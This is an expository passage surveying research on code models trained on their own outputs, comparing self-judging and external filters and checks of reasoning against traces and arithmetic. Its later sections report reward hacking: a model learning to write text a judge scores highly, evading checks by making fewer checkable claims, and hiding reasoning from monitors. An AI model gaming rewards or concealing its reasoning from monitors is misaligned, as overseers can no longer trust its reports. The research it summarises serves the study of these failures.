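A single round leaves open what happens when a model keeps training on its own approved work. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran five rounds with four code models from 2023 and 2024. In each round, the model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these for 3,000 steps. They compared five ways of filtering:

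- **No filter:** keep everything.
- **Compilation:** keep programs that Python can compile, which mainly means that they contain no syntax errors.
- **Form:** keep programs that have at least 50 tokens and little repetition.
- **Perplexity:** keep the quarter that the model itself finds most probable per token. This resembles the score that Huang and colleagues analysed.
- **Good or bad:** ask the model to label each program "good" or "bad", and keep the quarter with the highest value of log p(good) − log p(bad).

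The compilation and form filters are external, while the last two rely on the model's judgment of its own work. The table shows pass@1 percentages after five rounds, with HumanEval+ before the slash and MBPP+ after it.

| Filter | SantaCoder (1.1B) | StarCoder2 (3B) | Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | Code Llama (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 / 29.4 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 28.7 / 38.8 |
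| No filter | 7.3 / 1.9 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 13.4 / 21.4 |
| Compilation | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 17.1 / 9.0 |
| Form | 6.1 / 6.9 | 9.1 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 11.0 / 13.2 |
| Perplexity | 6.1 / 3.2 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Good or bad | 10.4 / 5.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 | 12.2 / 7.1 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

Every model scored far lower after training than before, whichever filter was used. The drops are much too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Coder, initially the best model, solved 61 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems before training and 7 after five rounds of training without a filter.

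The training data was mostly plain code. SantaCoder trained on code alone, and 20% to 30% of the data for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder was code-related text. The experiment therefore provides evidence about self-training on programs, but no direct evidence about false explanations.

### When a filter stops filtering

Song, Cai and Zhao explain the failure of self-judging filters with a theorem. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model writes program c for problem x, and r(x, c) the probability that the filter accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

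q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(c′ | x) · r(x, c′)

The sum runs over all programs c′ that the model might write. Z(x) is the overall share of samples that pass. Now suppose that the filter accepts every program for a problem with the same probability κ. The probabilities p(c′ | x) add up to 1, so

Z(x) = κ · Σ p(c′ | x) = κ

q(c | x) = p(c | x) · κ / κ = p(c | x)

If the filter accepts 90% of the right programs and 90% of the wrong ones, the accepted set has the same proportion of wrong programs as the unfiltered set. Filtering then only makes the training set smaller, and the generation-verification gap is zero.

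The theorem is correct, but it applies to any filter that gives every program the same score. A compiler, for example, stops filtering once every program compiles. The proof assumes equal scores, so it doesn't show that a model judging its own work will end up giving them. High scores alone don't make a filter useless, since one that keeps the best quarter can still work if good programs score 9.9 and bad ones 9.8. A judge can also do worse than the theorem describes, by preferring wrong programs to right ones.

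The theorem also assumes that the mix of problems stays fixed. But a judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones may still accept more answers to easy problems than to hard ones, which would shift the training set toward easy problems, as test filters do.

Song, Cai and Zhao also proved a more hopeful result. Suppose an external filter accepts at least a share z of the model's programs, and the model's own probability of accepting any program is within ε of the external filter's. Then the differences between the two resulting training distributions, summed over all programs, total at most 2ε/z. If z is 50% and ε is 5 percentage points, changing at most a tenth of the data in one training set would turn it into the other. A self-judging filter is therefore safe if it stays close to a good external one, but a developer has to compare the two to find out whether it does.

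The good-or-bad filter kept exactly 25% of the samples in every round by design, so its pass rate couldn't rise. The abstract nevertheless describes it as the clearest case of a rubber stamp, with acceptance scores rising while correctness fell. The perplexity filter's pass rate did rise with SantaCoder, from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while the MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. With StarCoder2, the pass rate hardly changed and the scores still fell.

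Running the accepted programs gives better evidence that a judge had stopped filtering. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the programs accepted by a self-judging filter counted as executable, compared with 33.4% of the unfiltered ones. The comparison is imperfect because the programs came from models with different training histories, but a useful judge should still have been able to pick out programs that run.

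### Whether external filters did better

Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training over many rounds needs external verification, but their results give this little support. The good-or-bad filter had the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and compilation had the best for Code Llama. On MBPP+, external filters were best for SantaCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, while training without a filter was best for StarCoder2 and Code Llama.

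The good-or-bad filter's lead of three or four problems out of 164 is also weak evidence. The paper describes an evaluation with 200 programs per problem, but every HumanEval+ score matches a whole number of solved problems, which suggests that each score comes from a single program per problem. At a score of 12%, the standard error would then be about 2.5 points, as large as the lead. With SantaCoder, the good-or-bad filter had the lowest score of all five after the fourth round and the highest after the fifth.

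With the compilation filter, 89.8% of the programs accepted in the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder counted as executable, almost three times the share without a filter. But that count appears to include programs that stop because a library is missing. In a separate analysis of 500 samples after one round with the compilation filter, 12.0% ran without any error and 76.2% stopped because a library was missing.

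In another test, the researchers added fresh, verified examples from outside the loop. After five rounds, the model kept 36% of its starting score with no filter, 25% with an execution filter, and 18% when verified examples also made up 5% of the training data. If a lack of external information had caused the decline, the model should have kept more of its score with each addition.

None of the external filters checked whether a program gave the right results. A function that returns 0 for every input compiles, and it passes the form filter if it is long enough. The experiment therefore compares self-judgement only with weak external rules, and does not show how well tests would have worked. Test filters have had mixed results in other multi-round experiments. The model trained with NExT improved at program repair over ten rounds, but ReST-EM's models got worse at new programming problems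 in the second round.

### Why unfiltered training helped some models and hurt others

In three experiments, researchers trained code models on the models' own unfiltered answers, with very different results. Zhang and colleagues reported that simple self-distillation improved all six of their models.

| | Zhang and colleagues | *Self-Verified Distillation* | Song, Cai and Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
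| Change in pass@1 after one round | +2.1 to +12.9 points (LiveCodeBench v6) | −2.1 and −1.1 points (LiveCodeBench v5 and v6) | −8 to −11 points (HumanEval+) |
| Models | Six models, 4 to 30 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B | Four older models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters |
| Training problems | About 10,000 competition problems | 9,168 mixed programming questions | Fixed set of prompts |
| Rounds | One | One | Five |

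**The number of rounds** can't explain the conflict, although it is the most obvious difference. After the first round, all four models that Song, Cai and Zhao trained had lost more than a quarter of their HumanEval+ score without filtering, and every filtered version was also below its starting point. Later rounds mostly made the losses worse. Existing results test this explanation more directly than any of the others.

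Restarting each round from the original model, as STaR and NExT do, might have limited the later decline. Song, Cai and Zhao did not try this and instead kept fine-tuning the model from the previous round. Restarting couldn't have prevented the first drop.

Zhang and colleagues found that sampling settings affected the results for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Without truncation, the result depended mainly on the product of two temperatures, the one used to generate the training answers and the one used at test time. A curve based on this product accounted for 75% of the variation in pass@1, which was highest when the product was near 1.2. Truncating the training samples kept the model above its original score over a wider range of temperatures.

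Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8. According to the loss formula for simple self-distillation, a temperature below 1 narrows the model's choices instead of spreading them out, which could explain why their model got worse at code. But the same settings, without any filter, raised its scores in mathematics and science, by 3.0 points on AIME 2026 and 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So the settings explain at most part of the decline in code. Neither team tested the other's settings on its own model and problems.

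**Model strength** explains less than it seems to about why some models improved and others got worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models gained 7.5 and 3.3 points, while the Qwen3-4B model that Lee and Liang used lost one or two. The models are different versions, but size can't account for the difference. A high initial score didn't protect a model over five rounds either. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-Coder started with the highest HumanEval+ score and ended with the lowest. However, all four models in that study are weaker than most of the ones that improved, and no experiment has trained weak and strong models in the same way to isolate the effect of strength.

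The effect of **the choice of problems** is untested. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on competition problems. Lee and Liang's questions also included code golf, where the goal is to write the shortest possible program, which is poor preparation for LiveCodeBench. Training on the same questions with a filter did help, so at least some of the questions were useful. The filter may have removed the unsuitable ones along with the wrong answers.

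**The amount of training** could also matter. In the first unfiltered round of the five-round study, the training loss was between 0.04 and 0.20. If this is the usual average per token, the models gave each token of their training samples a typical probability of 82% to 96%. They may have come close to memorizing 5,000 narrow examples. Yet Zhang and colleagues trained their instruction-following models on each answer about eight times, and those models improved. They trained the models that reason at length on each answer only about once, which may partly explain why most of these gained less. When they trained a model on gibberish, they compared different lengths of training on the same data, and the best scores came late. Song, Cai and Zhao used 3,000 steps in every round, so their results don't show whether shorter training would have done less damage.

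## Checking the reasoning as well as the code

None of the filters in these experiments checked the statements in a rationale against anything outside the model. A computer can check some statements by redoing a sum, or by running a program and looking up the value of a variable at a given line. Developers who want to score statements that can't be checked this way usually use another language model.

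In the earlier calculation, tests multiply the odds of a sound rationale by a/b, the pass rate of code after sound rationales divided by the pass rate after unsound ones. Suppose a second check accepts a share u of the sound rationales and a share v of the unsound ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the tests,

odds after filtering = [s / (1 − s)] · (a / b) · (u / v)

When a/b is 1, tests alone don't change the share of sound rationales. A check on the reasoning that accepts 95% of sound rationales and half of unsound ones would still raise that share from 30% to 45% in one round.

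### Recomputing the arithmetic

The most direct comparison over several rounds comes from mathematics. Xinyu Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on its own solutions to the school math problems in GSM8K. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. The strictest filter, called VSI, kept a solution if it met four conditions:

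1. The final answer is right.
2. At least 80% of the calculations that a script can find in the text, such as 9 × 5 = 45, are correct.
3. No named quantity changes by more than half between two mentions that are more than two steps apart.
4. Counts of people or objects are whole numbers and not negative.

The table shows percent accuracy on new GSM8K problems. Majority voting keeps the solutions that reach the model's most common answer. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording overlaps between solutions to the same problem, so a higher value means more repetitive output.

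| Filter | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Self-BLEU, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 0.32, 0.64 |
| Right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 0.31, 0.41 |
| Majority voting | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| VSI | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 0.30, 0.35 |

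With the answer filter, accuracy stopped rising after the third round, while VSI's kept rising. VSI did this with less data, keeping 30,983 solutions in the first round compared with the answer filter's 46,836. The unfiltered version is harder to compare because it trained on only one random solution per problem. Part of the gain in every row may come from learning to finish in time, since the tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length.

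In the paper's first round, about 16% of the solutions with right answers failed the arithmetic check. By the fifth round, that share was 21.2% without a filter, 15.3% with the answer filter and 9.1% with VSI. The answer filter therefore left the share of bad arithmetic almost unchanged. Zhang weakens confidence in these results by writing that the stability of each approach over many rounds "remains to be confirmed", although the tables cover five.

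VSI rejects about a third of the right answers, which Zhang calls lucky guesses. That is too strong, because about half of them passed the arithmetic check and failed one of the cruder rules. For example, the third rule can reject a sound solution that begins with "there are 12 apples" and says four steps later, after someone has eaten seven, "there are 5 apples". However, a manual audit found few wrong rejections. The filter also lets errors through. It allows one calculation in five to be wrong, and a solution in which the script finds no calculations passes the arithmetic check automatically. The check also doesn't test whether the solution uses the right calculation, such as adding or subtracting where the problem calls for it.

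For code, the equivalent would be to extract each claim about what an expression returns and run the expression:

```python
claims = [("round(2.5)", 3), ("list(range(1, 1))", [])]
sound = all(eval(expr) == value for expr, value in claims)   # False
```

The first claim, about `round(2.5)`, is false because Python returns 2. Tests of the program would miss this error. The hard part is extracting checkable claims from an explanation. `round(2.5)` is easy to find in a text, but a computer can refute "the loop skips the first element" only after it has been turned into a claim about the values that `x` takes.

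*VeryTrace* (2026) describes a general method that rewrites each reasoning step in a small formal language, recording the calculation and the earlier results it depends on. A program then checks the steps and returns any errors to the model for correction. Some inferences are hard to formalize this way, and if the rewriting changes a step's meaning, the program checks a claim that was not in the rationale.

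### Comparing stated values with a trace

Extraction is easier when the rationale's whole purpose is to simulate a program, because it then states values that an execution trace also contains. Take this loop:

```python
best = 0
for x in [2, 7, 5, 9]:
    if x > best:
        best = x
```

Suppose a model explains the loop as if the last line ran every time, whatever the condition says.

| After the pass with | Real value of `best` | Value in the rationale |
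|---|---|---|
| `x = 2` | 2 | 2 |
| `x = 7` | 7 | 7 |
| `x = 5` | 7 | 5 |
| `x = 9` | 9 | 9 |

The rationale ends with the right value, so a filter that compares only the result accepts it, while one that compares every value rejects it at the third pass. For the list `[2, 7, 5]`, the same misunderstanding would give 5 instead of 7, and checking the result would be enough. Like a test, a check on the result catches a false rule only for some inputs.

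In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) checked only the result. Their training data includes forward and backward rationales. A forward rationale follows a program's execution line by line from a given input to predict the output. A backward rationale starts from the output and works out an input that could have produced it. For the loop above, the output 9 means only that the largest number in the list is 9, so the backward rationale has to reason about conditions instead of exact values. Many lists satisfy those conditions, so there is no single correct trace to compare the rationale with.

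GPT-4o-mini wrote these rationales, and the researchers used them to train a different model, DeepSeekCoder with 6.7 billion parameters, so SemCoder is distillation rather than self-training. The filter kept a forward rationale if its predicted output matched the real one. Ding and colleagues read some of the accepted rationales and found that the intermediate reasoning occasionally relied on wrong assumptions about the code but still led to the right result.

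The model nevertheless learned more from these rationales than from real traces. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same programs, explained in different formats. On CruxEval's output questions, the copy trained on SemCoder's rationales scored 63.5%, compared with 50.9% for the copy trained on traces in the format that NExT gives its model as input, and 55.6% for the copy trained on a shorter trace format. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to the prose, which leaves out irrelevant values and explains why one state leads to the next. Training text can evidently be useful without being entirely true, so a developer who replaces flawed explanations with accurate but unreadable ones may make the model worse overall.

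In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) tried to make reasoning both accurate and readable. They ran Python programs with a debugging tool that records a trace of each executed line and changed variable, then had Qwen3-32B turn the trace into ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They compared this with CodeI/O, in which a teacher model reasons without a trace and gets feedback only on the output. OpenAI's o3 checked 200 samples and judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of the rationales built from traces, compared with 73.0% for CodeI/O.

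The effect on the trained model was much smaller. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.5% on seven reasoning tests after training on the translated traces, compared with 56.9% after training on the CodeI/O data and 56.7% with no further training. Training on the raw traces lowered the average to 36.4%. The translation can also reintroduce errors, since the translating model may miscopy a value or add a false reason for it.

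By 2026, developers were using translated traces on a far larger scale. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B write about 80 million descriptions of program runs. They discarded a description only if its final output was wrong. Adding the descriptions to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CruxEval's output questions from 48.5% to 75.5%. The descriptions may sum up a long loop in one sentence, which makes them easier to learn from but leaves fewer values to check.

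The researchers also trained models to simulate their own programs on a problem's example tests and submit the program that seemed to pass the most tests. This raised the success rate on competition problems by up to 5.5 points. The model does not see the expected output during the simulation, so it can't steer its reasoning toward that output as a model with a hint can.

### Several predictions about the same run

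Another approach is to ask the model several questions about one run and reward each right answer. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, generate these questions automatically from a trace. They ask which line runs next, or what value and type a variable has after a given step. The reward combines the answers with the predicted output:

reward = 2 · [(1 − α) · R_output + α · R_steps]

R_output is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise. R_steps is the share of up to ten step questions that the model answers correctly, and α is 0.5. The model also practises finding an input that produces a given output, and a computer checks its answer by running the program.

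The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on REval, which tests how well a model can follow a program's execution. Both trained versions started with the same kind of fine-tuning on a teacher model's reasoning.

| Version | Final output | Values and types of variables | Next line to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.3% | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| Rewarded for outputs only | 82.3% | 67.2% | 51.4% |
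| Rewarded for outputs and steps | 83.2% | 74.5% | 73.0% |

The model rewarded for outputs improved by 22 points at predicting them but by less than two at predicting the next line. A model can therefore get much better at predicting outputs while a large part of its understanding of a program stays almost unchanged. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of step rewards, because only the version trained with them had practised next-line questions. But that version also did better at writing code. After further training with test rewards, it averaged 57.1% on programming tests, compared with 54.9% for the version that had started with output rewards.

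ExecVerify rewards the model's answers to its questions and doesn't check the model's free-form reasoning. It scores each question separately, so if one of five questions was about the third pass of the loop above, a model whose only mistake was answering 5 instead of 7 would still receive 1.8 of the 2 points.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, make an early error more expensive. In their method, CodeThinker, the model divides a program into blocks. For each block, it copies the code, writes its thoughts and lists the values of the variables afterwards. A script compares the code and the values with the real trace:

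R_process = 2 · Σₜ wₜ · (δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δₜ) / Σₜ wₜ

Here δₜ is 1 if block t is correct and 0 otherwise, and the weight wₜ is larger for blocks with more branches and loops. Because the formula multiplies the δ values, one wrong block removes the credit for every later block. The model gets up to 2 more points for the right output, but only if every block is correct.

For example, with four blocks weighted 1, 1, 1 and 2, a perfect answer earns 4 points. If the third block contains a false value, the process reward is 2 · (1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, and the model gets nothing for the output, even if the output is correct.

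But CodeThinker treats an outermost loop as a single block. In the loop above, it would compare the value of `best` only after the last pass, when both the trace and the rationale have 9, so the false 5 would not be penalized. CodeThinker also doesn't check the written thoughts. For the initial training data, Qwen3-32B filled in thoughts around variable values that were already there, so they too are explanations written after seeing the answer.

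Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 82.6% on three output-prediction tests after this training, compared with 79.2% for a method that rewards only the output. Removing the rule about earlier errors from a version without CodeThinker's sampling method lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

Qin and colleagues also measured the share of blocks that the model completed before its first error. It rose from 14.6% to 55.1%, but 82.6% of outputs were right, so many right outputs must still have come after a block that did not match the trace. Their claim that the method can "completely resolve" reward hacking (high scores without the intended skill) therefore goes too far.

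### Statements that no trace can settle

A trace shows what a program does, but not what it should do. The function `count_at_most` from the experiment on false beliefs returns 1 for `[4, 9, 9, 12]` and a limit of 9. Suppose its rationale reads:

> Only the 4 is below 9, so the function returns 1. This is correct because "at most 9" excludes 9 itself.

The trace confirms the first sentence, but it contains nothing that contradicts the second, which is false. Nor would it contradict a false statement about why a programmer chose one design over another, or whether a change will confuse users.

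Traces do cover statements about how existing code works, and the software agents studied by Wang, Huang and colleagues got these wrong more often than statements about the task. But those agents worked on large projects, while the trace methods above were developed on short programs. Ding and colleagues left out programs that use random numbers or outside resources such as files, and Maimon and colleagues dropped traces with more than 10,000 events.

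### How much a strict check discards

Requiring every step to be true would leave almost no training data from long rationales. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step rationale is entirely right 60% of the time and a fifty-step one only 8%. Of the 212 successful agent runs in the same study, only seven contained no false statement.

A strict check also favours easy problems, since they need fewer steps. It rejects the most solutions in the early rounds, when the model makes the most mistakes. Zhang planned for this by lowering the required share of correct calculations from 80% to 50% whenever fewer than 500 solutions passed, but this relaxes the check when the model's reasoning is worst.

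Developers can still use a rationale that contains a false step. They can give that step a weight of zero in training, as Slinko and colleagues do with agents' mistakes, or give partial credit, as CodeThinker does. Both methods require a way to identify the false step.

### Separate scores for explanations

Developers have tried scoring the text of an explanation when a program can't check its statements. In *LEDEX*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to explain a bug and then repair it. They first collected 13,735 explanations from GPT-3.5-Turbo whose repairs passed the tests, and treated them all as correct. They fine-tuned the models on this data, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the repair and the explanation.

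The explanation reward depends on similarity to the accepted explanations of the same bug. A language model called RoBERTa turns each text into a list of numbers, and S is the average similarity between the new explanation's numbers and those of the accepted ones:

explanation reward = (50 · S − 35) / 3

The reward is 5 when S is 1, 0 when S is 0.7 and −5 when S is 0.4. Because the two rewards are separate, a good diagnosis can be rewarded even when the repair that follows fails, unlike in NExT.

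The weakness is that the reference texts can be wrong. If an accepted explanation of `largest` says that the loop skips the first element, a new explanation scores higher for repeating that claim. Similarity is also an imprecise measure of correctness, since two sentences can be identical except for one wrong value or a missing "not".

The explanations did improve. Developers rated explanations of 50 bugs from 1 (completely wrong or misleading) to 5 (correct, with a detailed hint for the repair). StarCoder's average rose from 1.73 to 2.60 after fine-tuning and to 2.76 after reinforcement learning, compared with 3.21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on explanations filtered only by tests. Reinforcement learning rewarded repairs as well as explanations, so even the final 0.16 points may not be due to the explanation reward.

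Jiang and colleagues also tried self-training, fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B on explanations and repairs it had written itself. This raised its pass@1 on MBPP and HumanEval by 7.7 points, measured after the model had one attempt to explain and repair each failed program. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's data raised it by 14.1 points.

A trained judge can score any explanation, which makes it less restrictive than comparing texts with a fixed set of references. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one to score reasoning about code for *Posterior-GRPO*, a method they later renamed ReCode. They had a large Qwen model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce an improved and a deliberately worsened version of each text. The versions differed in factual accuracy, missing or redundant steps, and the links between steps. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give the better version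 a higher score.

During reinforcement learning, this score counts only if the program passes all its tests:

reward = R_format + R_tests + R_tests · R_reasoning

The reward uses R_format and R_tests, which are each 0 or 1, and R_reasoning, which is the judge's score between 0 and 1. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 57.4% on a set of programming tests, compared with 54.9% when the reward ignored the reasoning.

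### Reasoning that only looks right

The condition on passing tests matters a great deal. When Fan and colleagues added the judge's score to the reward for every sample, the model learned to write text that the judge scored highly. The score came close to its maximum of 1.0 within 50 training steps, while the model's programming stopped improving.

Counting the score only for working programs prevented this runaway increase, but only the judge can separate a true explanation of a working program from a false one. When all eight samples for a problem pass, their rewards differ only by the judge's score. If the judge scores the sound explanation of `largest` higher, training will then favour it over the claim about a skipped element. But a judge that scores the false claim higher makes that claim more likely than it would have been without a judge.

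In a test with pairs of rationales, the judge picked the better one only 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Each pair contained sound reasoning that had led to a correct program and flawed reasoning that had led to an incorrect one, so the judge never had to choose between two explanations of working code, which is the case that matters most. Fan and colleagues built the test this way because they assume that correct code almost always rests on sound reasoning. The false statements in successful agent runs show that this assumption is doubtful for long rationales.

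Even a better judge would see only the text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) points out that such a judge can assess whether visible reasoning plausibly supports an answer, but not whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer. This becomes a safety problem when developers monitor the visible reasoning for misbehaviour, because penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep misbehaving (Baker et al., 2025).

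Checks against a calculation or a trace are harder to fool, since persuasive wording can't change a recorded value. A model could still evade them by writing fewer statements that a program can check. VSI's arithmetic check allows this, because a solution without calculations passes automatically. But for the model trained with VSI, the share of right answers in which the script found no calculation fell from about 22% in the first round to 12% in the fifth.
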